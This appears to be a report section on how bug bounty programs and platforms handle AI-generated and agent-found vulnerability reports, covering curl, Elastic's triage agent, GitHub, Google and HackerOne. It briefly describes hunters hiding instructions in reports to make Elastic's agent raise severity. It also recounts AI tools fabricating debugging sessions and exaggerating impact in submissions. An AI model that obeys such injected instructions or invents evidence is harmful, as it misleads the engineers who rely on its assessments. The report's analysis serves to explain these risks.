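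| Agent-confirmed finding | Found the flaw and demonstrated it | Polished text, usually with steps or a script that work |

Owners can usually expose untested chatbot text by trying to reproduce the claim. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, analyzed an example in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the sender's AI had made up the debugging session offered as evidence. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he described other poor reports that the team often suspected were AI work but could not immediately identify as such.

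curl added a question about AI use to its submission form, but after three or four honest answers, people stopped admitting that they used AI.

Unless the sender explains how they found a bug, owners can't reliably tell whether a person found it and used AI to write the report or an agent confirmed it. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports in recent months and that AI had played some part in every one. He recognises AI use by the language, length and detail of a report, but these show only that a model wrote the text. Writing reports was the most common use of AI in HackerOne's 2025 survey, so owners can't use a count of "AI reports" to work out how often agents' findings are valid.

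### Elastic's triage agent

Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, received more than 1,390 reports through its HackerOne program in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to its *Agents vs. agents*. An engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to assess a typical report, so assessing all of them would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours, or about one engineer's full working time over those six months. Elastic blames AI-generated reports for the rise but doesn't publish how many there were or what share were valid. Its analysts spend most of their time on reports that they close as informative or not applicable, which was already a problem before language models.

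Elastic responded with an agent of its own, which runs on Claude. HackerOne's automatic check comes first, and Elastic's system takes only the reports that this check sends on for validation. It handles them in four steps:

1. **Analysis.** The model works through eight stages, from summarising the claim to recommending what to do. The most important stage asks who could realistically carry out the attack and whether that person already has the access they would gain.
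2. **Adversarial review.** A separate review starts from the original report and reaches its own view before it can see the analysis. If it fundamentally disagrees with the analysis, the system stops and passes both views to an engineer.
3. **Reproduction.** For reports that seem worth testing, a temporary machine installs the affected Elastic product and runs the hunter's steps. The test environment normally has no internet access, and the machine shuts down after 30 minutes.
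4. **Human decision.** The system posts its assessment as an internal comment on HackerOne. An engineer then decides what to tell the hunter and whether to open a ticket.

The analysis depends on rules about Elastic's own products that a general-purpose model or a hackbot would not have. For example, several Elasticsearch features fetch data from outside addresses by design, so a report of server-side request forgery is valid only if the request bypasses a security control or comes from a user who shouldn't be able to make it.

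A hunter could also hide instructions to the model in a report, such as an order to raise the severity. Elastic's main protection is that the agent can't contact anyone or open tickets, so a tricked agent can mislead the engineer but can't act alone.

The analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15 per report, and a reproduction costs another $0.80 to $4.90. If 30% of reports reach reproduction, as in Elastic's cost breakdown, the average is $0.74 to $2.62 per report, which fits its headline figure of about $2. But Elastic also writes that the analysis rejects roughly 70% of reports and that about 40% of the rest go on to reproduction, which would be only 12% of the total. Reproduction confirms about half of the findings it tests, so it confirms about 6% or 15% of the reports that the agent receives, depending on which figure is right.

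### What 85% agreement means

Elastic compared its agent's decisions with its engineers' past decisions on 764 reports, and they matched 85% of the time. Like the accuracy of a scanner's filter, this rate is a poor measure of how many real flaws the agent misses. If engineers had rejected 80% of the reports, a tool that rejected every report would match them 80% of the time while missing every real flaw.

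An earlier test shows how much the agreement rate can hide. On a sample of 300 reports, five rounds of adjustment raised agreement from 75% to 84%, and precision from 52% to 68%. Precision here presumably means the share of the agent's recommended acceptances that engineers had also accepted. Elastic doesn't give the share of valid reports that the agent wrongly rejected, and the two published figures leave it wide open:

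| Valid reports per 100 | Valid reports the agent accepts | Invalid reports it accepts | Valid reports it rejects | Agreement | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 | 12 | 4 | 84% | 68% |
| 20 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 84% | 67% |

An agent that missed 4 of 30 real flaws would be useful, but one that missed 12 of 20 would be dangerous unless a person checked its work.

Agreement on old reports also doesn't show how accurate the agent is on new ones. Elastic wrote the agent's rules and chose its examples using its whole history of about 3,300 reports, and it doesn't say that it kept the 764 test reports separate. The agent may have done well partly because its developers had already corrected its mistakes on similar or identical cases. New reports also differ from old ones because more of them come from AI and HackerOne's check now removes many of the easy rejections first. Elastic acknowledges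 that performance on new reports is "the number that matters" and has promised to publish it.

Nobody knows in advance which reports an engineer would judge differently from the agent. This makes it hard to divide the work as Elastic suggests, with the agent handling most reports and engineers taking the difficult 15%. The adversarial review catches some of these reports, but it uses the same model, which can make the same mistake twice.

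Elastic argues that the agent's mistakes waste time but don't reduce safety, because a person reviews every report. The risk is that the reviewer trusts the agent too much. Early versions of the agent accepted the hunter's description without checking it in more than 30% of analyses, and Elastic considers this the hardest bias to counter in both people and AI. An engineer who starts from the agent's confident rejection of a report may be swayed just as easily.

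When Elastic ran the agent on its full history of reports, the agent wrongly rejected more XSS reports than expected. Access control was the hardest category to judge, and it is also difficult for hackbots.

### curl: from invented flaws to too many real ones

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. It is written in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, so it can have memory errors that are rare in ordinary web applications. Hunters can also read all of its source code. Its experience is therefore informative about AI-assisted reports but says little about how well AI tests websites.

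The confirmed rate, the share of all submissions that curl accepted as vulnerabilities, fell sharply in 2025 and then recovered:

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Less than half the 2025 rate | About 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate; more than one a day by May | 15–16% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

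Between 2019 and July 2025, curl's bounty paid more than $90,000 for 81 real flaws. Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the submissions in 2025 were "AI slop". The other 80% must also have been worse than the reports of 2024, perhaps because many contained AI text that the team didn't recognise. If they had been as good, about 12% of all submissions would have been valid, instead of 5%.

According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the program ended on 31 January 2026. curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and the number of reports dropped substantially. The end of rewards may not have been the only reason, as Stenberg wondered in *curl security moves again* (2026) whether senders hadn't found the new place to report. GitHub's system suited curl poorly because the team couldn't publish rejected reports or label them as slop. On 1 March, curl returned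 to HackerOne without restoring the rewards.

The reports came back in larger numbers and were much better. When a reader asked what curl had done, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But curl had just stopped paying for reports, which may have driven away people who invented flaws in the hope of a reward. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) lists more than two dozen other projects whose developers had noticed the same trend, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, so better tools are the more likely explanation.

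In early 2025, curl received two reports a week and confirmed 5% of them, so it learned of one real vulnerability every ten weeks. By May 2026, it was receiving more than one report a day, according to Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026), and learning of about one vulnerability a week. Users benefited, but the volunteers and staff who handle security had far more to do. Stenberg wrote that his wife had, for the first time, raised concerns about his working hours.

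Good reports can also take longer to judge than bad ones. A developer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but may need hours or days to decide whether an unusual combination of settings puts anyone at risk. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports described ordinary bugs with no security consequences. Stenberg finds that AI models are still poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability, although he adds that human reporters are too.

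In October, curl received about ten new reports a day for several days, and the team changed its rules again. As Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), hunters must now report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, while high and critical ones still go privately through HackerOne. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity, so the change moves most of the work into the open, where outsiders can help assess reports and write fixes. It also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. curl can't ignore minor flaws, because researchers can appeal to the wider CVE program, and another body may then catalogue the flaw anyway.

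### Forty-five findings from Anthropic

The best example of machine-tested findings that an owner judged comes from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, which searches important open-source projects. curl joined voluntarily after Anthropic found a high-severity flaw in its code. On 5 November, Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities with code to reproduce them. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

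| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing, but only five identified a vulnerability. Code that reproduces a finding can prove that curl behaves as described, but not that an attacker gains anything from that behaviour. XBOW's validators have the same limitation when a website's behaviour is intentional. In the one completely wrong report, Anthropic's proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

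The 11% figure slightly understates how well the scanner did. Anthropic had rated 44 of the findings low severity and one medium, so it hadn't presented them as serious. curl had also recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the rejected findings might have been accepted a year earlier.

Another 25 findings, all of low severity, arrived in early December. In his weekly email of 5 December, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the team would leave them until after its next release, for which it already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce. He has said that curl may reconsider participating if the findings remain this trivial.

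### GitHub's two programs

GitHub's bug bounty covers its code-hosting platform, including the live website, so it is closer to XBOW's kind of work than curl is. In May 2026, GitHub wrote that it had no problem with AI tools but had seen a sharp increase in reports that showed no real security impact. Some described attacks that wouldn't work, some had no working demonstration, and others covered problems that GitHub's rules exclude. GitHub now requires a working proof of concept and expects hunters to check the output of any tool before they submit it. For findings that lead to a fix but pose no significant risk, it gives merchandise instead of money.

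The queue kept growing, and in July GitHub (2026) divided the program. Anyone can still report to the public program, while hunters with a good record can join a permanent private one that pays three to four times as much. The new terms apply to reports from 27 July:

| Severity | Public payment | Private payment | Findings needed to join the private program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
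| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

A hunter has to meet only one of the four conditions. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), public payments at every level are at most half of what they were. GitHub says it wants hunters to earn more by "submitting better", not by submitting more. But a hunter can qualify with seven low-severity findings, which suits a tool that finds many simple flaws.

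GitHub also set a minimum Signal, HackerOne's average score per report, for the public program. Hunters who don't yet meet it can make up to four submissions to establish a record. The minimum should stop people who repeatedly report invented flaws, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a hackbot. Because Signal ignores duplicates and reports marked informative, XBOW's record from June 2025, with 433 accepted reports and 36 marked not applicable, would give a Signal of about 6 out of a possible 7. GitHub has partly addressed this by marking reports of problems on its exclusion list as not applicable, which lowers Signal.

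GitHub has not published how many reports it received or what share were valid, either before or after the change, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the new terms worked.

### Google's freeze

Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program covers software the company publishes, including the Go programming language and the Angular web framework. The program opened in 2022. It paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026).

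Google first tightened the rules in March 2026. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) attributes the change to two kinds of AI-generated reports. Some described made-up ways to trigger a flaw, and others identified real coding mistakes in code that could never run or where the mistake had little effect on security. Google began requiring stronger proof for some projects, such as a successful reproduction in its automated testing system, and stopped paying for certain minor flaws. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported the change as a ban on AI-generated submissions, but the rule it quotes concerns the quality of the proof.

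The stricter rules weren't enough, and since 1 October the program has accepted no new reports of vulnerabilities in Google's open-source products. Google attributed the freeze to a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google still accepts reports about the supply chain, such as a compromised software component, and will honour earlier submissions. It directs other hunters to its remaining bounty programs or to a separate program that pays for repairs. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

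Google's complaint seems to contradict Stenberg, who wrote in the same month that invented reports had practically disappeared. Payment may explain part of the difference, since curl no longer pays for reports and Google did. The two may also be describing similar reports in different words. Around 85% of curl's submissions in spring 2026 were not vulnerabilities, so Stenberg could also have said that the vast majority were invalid. Google hasn't said how many of its invalid reports described real bugs, and without that number its statement is weak evidence that the AI tools were hallucinating.

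The freeze covers only a small part of what Google pays hunters to examine. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that in spring 2026 Google also lowered payments for Chrome flaws and raised maximum rewards for Android, where it now favours flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding.

Other owners have kept their programs open but lost the funding for rewards. The developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, still accept and assess reports but no longer pay for them. The shared fund that had covered their rewards stopped paying in 2026, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

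### Owners that gained from AI testing

curl's most productive outside testers also use AI. Engineers at the security company Aisle spent about a year searching its code with their own tools, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in curl. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg reports "nothing but positive experiences". He credits accurate findings backed by skilled people, and Aisle's staff have also contributed several dozen code changes. Aisle took on some of the work that other senders leave to the owner.

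In a comment on Stenberg's April post, a developer of HAProxy, software that distributes traffic among servers, welcomed the rise in reports. Some of the bugs had been in the code for more than ten years, and a later feature could have made them exploitable. He expected that fixing bugs early would lead to fewer urgent releases, though he found the work exhausting.

Google's own testing is the most relevant to web scanning. Keverenge reports that its PageBreak agent has found more than 500 XSS flaws in Google's web applications. By comparison, all the hackbots on HackerOne together submitted about 440 valid XSS reports in the year to June 2025. An owner that runs the agent itself can decide what to test and doesn't have to pay several hunters to compete for the same flaw, but it still has to repair what the agent finds. GrapheneOS, which develops a security-focused version of Android, says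 that vulnerabilities found by AI inside and outside Google have left the company "completely overwhelmed" and are affecting its Android security fixes.

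## How the platforms changed their rules and services

Program owners could tighten their own programs' rules, but HackerOne had to decide whether to allow AI agents on its platform. It admitted them in February 2025, more than a year before GitHub and Google changed their terms. As the number of reports grew, it added penalties, identity checks and more automated triage. HackerOne and Bugcrowd also began selling their own automated tests, which compete with the hunters on their platforms.

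### The rules for hackbots

HackerOne wrote its first hackbot rules because such systems were already sending reports. XBOW alone had submitted 65 in about three months. Prins, in *Welcome, Hackbots*, set out four principles:

- A hackbot must follow the policy of each program it tests, as well as HackerOne's general rules.
- Human experts must investigate and confirm every potential vulnerability before submission.
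- The operator, meaning the person or company running the hackbot, is responsible for what it does.
- The operator can earn bounties on the same terms as any other hunter.

Prins justified the human check by noting that people can misuse hackbots, as they can any powerful tool. He wrote that hackbots must not operate fully autonomously "yet". HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* now contains the same principles without the word "yet". It also lets hunters test with "autonomous or semi-autonomous agents", so the rule seems to require a person to check the agent's findings before submission, but not to watch every request. XBOW's review before submission fits this reading. However, HackerOne sees only the report, so it can't tell how long the reviewer spent on it.

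A program that banned "automatic scanners" removed XBOW after it entered, which shows how operators are held responsible in practice. Real findings would not have excused XBOW, because the program had banned the method. XBOW has not named the program or said whether HackerOne also took action. It lost access to that program's targets but continued in other programs.

### What individual programs allow

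Such bans are common. *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the toolmaker pwnkit, covers the policies of all 590 programs that pwnkit's researcher account could see in May 2026. Pwnkit used software to search the policies for words such as "automated" and "scanner".

| Policy on automated testing | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bans it | 131 | 22.2% |
| Discourages it or asks for caution | 198 | 33.6% |
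| Doesn't mention it | 259 | 43.9% |
| Explicitly allows it, with a limit on traffic | 2 | 0.3% |

Of the 231 programs that paid bounties and were open to reports, 59 (about a quarter) banned automation. These counts are approximate because they come from a word search, which can fail to distinguish a ban on scanning from a refusal to accept unchecked scanner results.

pwnkit argues that an agent is at risk even in the 259 programs that don't mention automation, because silence doesn't amount to consent. HackerOne's code supports a more relaxed reading. It encourages hunters to use AI for finding vulnerabilities, provided that they respect each program's restrictions. pwnkit also writes that companies must declare which of their reports come from agents, but neither the code nor HackerOne's terms for researchers contains that requirement.

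In mid-2025, HackerOne's Prins advised owners who restricted automated testing to consider rewriting their rules to focus on the quality of findings rather than how hunters discovered them. He wrote that owners should "treat AIs like humans" and hold them to the same standard. He also advised owners to check that their reward tables still favoured the flaws that mattered most to their business, since hackbots were getting better at finding low- and medium-severity ones. Finally, he recommended investing in validation and suggested a HackerOne product for it.

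Judging reports by their quality is fair to a hunter with a good agent, but it doesn't protect the site during testing. An agent can send thousands of requests before it writes a report, and those requests could cause an outage even if the report is excellent. A site owner who drops a ban on automation therefore still needs limits on traffic and on dangerous tests.

### Individuals and collectives on the leaderboard

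In the summer of 2025, after XBOW reached first place in the US, HackerOne split its leaderboard into individuals and collectives. HackerOne said the change would show viewers more clearly whether hunters achieved their results alone or as part of a group.

The announcement called the second group "AI-powered collectives", but many individual hunters also use AI. HackerOne also plans to make it easier for human researchers to form collectives. The change addressed the complaints about competing with a company for rank. It did not affect competition for bounties, because a flaw that a company reports first is a duplicate for everyone else, whichever list the company is on.

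### Penalties, identity checks and a new queue

The 2025 rules were designed for a small number of known hackbots. HackerOne rewrote its code of conduct in spring 2026, once many hunters had capable agents. According to Lee, reports still had to be valid and reproducible. The revision made clear that hunters are responsible for what they submit, even if a tool wrote the first draft.

HackerOne now prohibits large volumes of reports that owners can't act on, fabricated claims, and invented technical details such as web addresses that don't exist. A report closes as not applicable if it has no proof of concept or if its only evidence is a video. Repeatedly exaggerating severity is a violation as well. The penalties for mass submission are among the harsher ones in the code:

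| Offence | Response to a first offence | 12-month ban | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale submission of poor or unverified reports, including through misuse of AI | Final warning | Second offence | Third offence |
| Abusive language or harassment | Final warning | Second offence | Third offence |
| Reputation farming or use of several accounts | First warning | Fourth offence | Fifth offence |
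| Unsafe testing or disruption of a service | Educational notice | Fifth offence | Sixth offence |

HackerOne treats the table as a minimum but reserves the right to be more lenient or more severe. It doesn't define how many reports count as "large-scale". The order of severity is surprising, since an agent that disrupts a customer's website can do more harm than one that sends fifty worthless reports. The order makes more sense if it is meant to protect triage, which worthless reports overload.

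Hunters can collect reputation quickly by reporting one flaw in a widely used product, such as GlobalProtect, to every program that runs it. Unless a program's policy says otherwise, the code now also requires them to make a reasonable effort to notify the product's maker first.

Between July and September 2026, HackerOne began requiring hunters to verify their identity before submitting to paid programs. Lee presents this as a way to manage volume, but it should also make penalties easier to enforce, since bans work only if hunters can't return under another name. The requirement doesn't apply to VDPs, the unpaid programs where XBOW earned many of its points.

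HackerOne also changed the order in which it handles reports. Sprague wrote in July that triage now gives priority to researchers with a record of valid, reproducible findings that nobody else had reported, so others wait longer. A researcher's record is one of the few clues to a report's quality before anyone has checked it, though relying on it is in tension with the earlier advice to judge the finding and not its source. Sprague accepts that the system is fair only if talented newcomers can rise quickly and hunters can rebuild their scores after a report is unfairly closed.

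HackerOne then added more automation. Its agents already closed clear-cut cases, and Lee says the company extended this gradually, after the agents had proved more accurate than its existing baseline. In October 2026, HackerOne triaged about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier. Submissions in the preceding quarter were 2.3 times as high as a year before, so the company had roughly kept up. In October, it also validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours.

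These figures measure speed. Hunters can appeal an automatic closure and programs can reopen any closed report, but both depend on someone noticing the mistake. Experienced hunters know when to object, but a beginner who has found a real flaw and explained it badly may accept the closure.

### Platforms that test as well as host

HackerOne also began selling automated triage in April 2026, when it launched h1 Validation to help companies cope with flaws discovered by AI. According to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*, agents merge duplicate findings, check findings against known patterns of false positives and try to reproduce the flaws in the customer's own systems. Human researchers review what the agents can't test. Elastic built its own agent for much the same work.

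Validation helps owners deal with hunters' reports, whereas HackerOne's automated penetration testing can find flaws before any hunter does. SecurityBrief Australia's *HackerOne stories* dates the launch of this service, Agentic PTaaS (penetration testing as a service), to late January 2026. Singh and Prins (2026) explain in *Responsible AI at HackerOne* that agents explore the target, exploit its flaws and write the reports, and that human experts check the findings before the customer's engineers see them. This is roughly the rule HackerOne set for hackbots. By default, a human must approve decisions with serious consequences, such as paying a bounty.

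Bugcrowd followed on 28 July with Savant Pathseeker, whose agents continuously test a customer's public web applications and their APIs. According to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026), each finding comes with a reproducible proof, and the customer can stop the agents with a manual switch. Bugcrowd argues that manual tests leave important systems unchecked for months, while scanners cover everything but report flaws that may not be exploitable. Customers can call in Bugcrowd's human researchers for systems that need a closer look.

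Both companies present the agents as partners for human hunters. Bugcrowd's chief technology officer, Braden Russell, said that researchers find business logic flaws and broken access controls "that automation and AI simply can't find", but XBOW's agents had already found access control flaws in Redmine and Spree. People may still be much better at finding such flaws, but neither company gave detection rates for its agents when it described these services.

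The platforms' interests differ from their hunters' in a new way. Suppose a customer has both a bounty program and an automated test. If the test finds an XSS flaw on Monday and a hunter reports it on Tuesday, the customer has had an earlier warning and the platform has sold a test, but the hunter's report is a duplicate and probably earns nothing. A change in HackerOne's pricing may also have weakened its interest in hunters' earnings. Its 2023 customer terms still set a default fee of 20% on rewards, but The CyberSec Guru reports that the company has since moved towards subscriptions.

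HackerOne (2026) also forbids researchers to use its platform to build or modify a product that competes with its own, under terms that took effect on 11 May. XBOW used its HackerOne campaign to improve a penetration testing product, and HackerOne now sells one too. A company that did the same today could be in breach, depending on how strictly HackerOne reads the clause.

### Did hunters' reports train the models?

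HackerOne's launch of Agentic PTaaS led researchers to ask whether the company had trained its agents on their bug reports. A report can contain a new attack technique and working code, so a researcher whose reports trained an agent would have helped build a competitor without being paid for it.

According to SC Media, which cites The Register, Sprague denied that HackerOne trains generative AI models on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data, either itself or through other companies. She added that its AI system, Hai, is meant to deliver validated reports and rewards faster, not to replace researchers. Bugcrowd and Intigriti, another bug bounty platform, said they also have policies against training models on researchers' data.

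Singh and Prins later put in writing HackerOne's promise not to use confidential data to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve language models. The promise also binds HackerOne's AI suppliers, including Anthropic, which are not allowed to keep the data. It is limited to confidential data, so it may not cover reports that hunters and owners have agreed to publish.

The contract gives HackerOne more freedom than the promise suggests. Under the May 2026 terms, hunters keep ownership of their reports but grant HackerOne a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use them for its business, "including to provide and develop our products or services". The clause neither mentions nor rules out AI training. This isn't evidence that HackerOne trains on the reports, and a platform needs a broad licence just to store and share them. But if the company changed its policy, the licence would still cover old reports.

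A model can also use a report without being trained on it. When Hai checks whether a new submission is a duplicate, it reads the report as part of its instructions for that task, and the model doesn't change. HackerOne acknowledges this kind of use. The CyberSec Guru, citing HackerOne's documentation, says that agents running a live test can't access past reports unless a user supplies one, for example to check whether a fix worked.

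The argument returned in August 2026 because of HackerOne's own advertising. Joel Margolis, a bounty hunter since 2017, wrote in an essay summarised by the security newsletter tl;dr sec that HackerOne had first promoted its Continuous Testing product as trained on "12+ years of real-world vulnerability data and your prior H1 Bounty findings". The co-founders withdrew the claim after researchers protested. The CyberSec Guru found similar wording on the h1 Validation page, though there it described how Hai directs its testing, not how HackerOne trained it.

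HackerOne says its testing methods come from expert frameworks, industry standards, its own research and the experience of its researcher community, and that it doesn't pool confidential reports to create them. That answers the question about training, but not the broader objection that staff who have seen thousands of reports can't help learning from them, and that the company can sell a product that reflects what they learned. Platforms have always learned from hunters in this way, but they can now use that knowledge to build automated tools that compete with hunters.

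### How the platforms' AI rules compare

The platforms agree that hunters may use AI but must answer for the results. HackerOne also sets specific rules for hackbots, requires a human check before submission and publishes a scale of penalties. SC Media reports that Bugcrowd and Intigriti also hold researchers accountable when they use AI.

YesWeHack takes a similar position. In *Write triager-grade Bug Bounty reports with Claude Code*, pwnii (2026) says that using AI isn't a problem in itself, but that an unsupervised model exaggerates the impact, makes up details and pads the text. YesWeHack rejects reports that make claims without evidence. It has also released a free add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that checks draft reports for missing evidence. The add-on doesn't search for bugs, so it helps hunters document their findings without adding to the number of automated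 searches.

The platforms' requirements differ, but an honest hunter can meet all of them by reproducing each flaw and reading the report before sending it. HackerOne's human check is the main obstacle for an operator with a fully automatic pipeline. Individual programs can be stricter than any platform, as XBOW discovered.

### Pay for routine bugs

Hunters also worry about money, and HackerOne largely agrees with them. In her November 2026 interview with Zorz, Sprague said that it would become harder to earn money from routine findings, because programs have less reason to pay for bugs that automated tools find easily. She responded to the worry by saying that total payouts were still growing, and had grown faster in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year.

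Total payouts rose by 26% in the first half of the year, but the average payment per submission may have fallen. If submissions grew by 76% over the same period, as they did in March, the average fell by about 28%. Some of that drop would come from an increase in worthless reports, but valid reports can also earn less. GitHub and Google, for example, have both cut what they pay for minor flaws. HackerOne's figures up to June 2025 showed a slight rise in the average reward for XSS, so any decline there is recent.

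Beginners are likely to suffer most. They have usually started with simple flaws, which now pay less and attract the most automated competition. Their reports also wait longer under the new triage order.

Margolis argues that companies would do better to build their own bounty systems with modern language models than to pay HackerOne's fees. Sprague answers that a crowd offers variety. She argues that models trained on similar data tend to miss the same things, and that running one model a hundred times gives variations on a single approach. Codex's two runs on XBOW's challenges partly support her, since it solved mostly the same ones each time. But hunters who all use the same few models also lose some of that variety, and the platforms haven't published figures on how many valid findings come from people working without these models.
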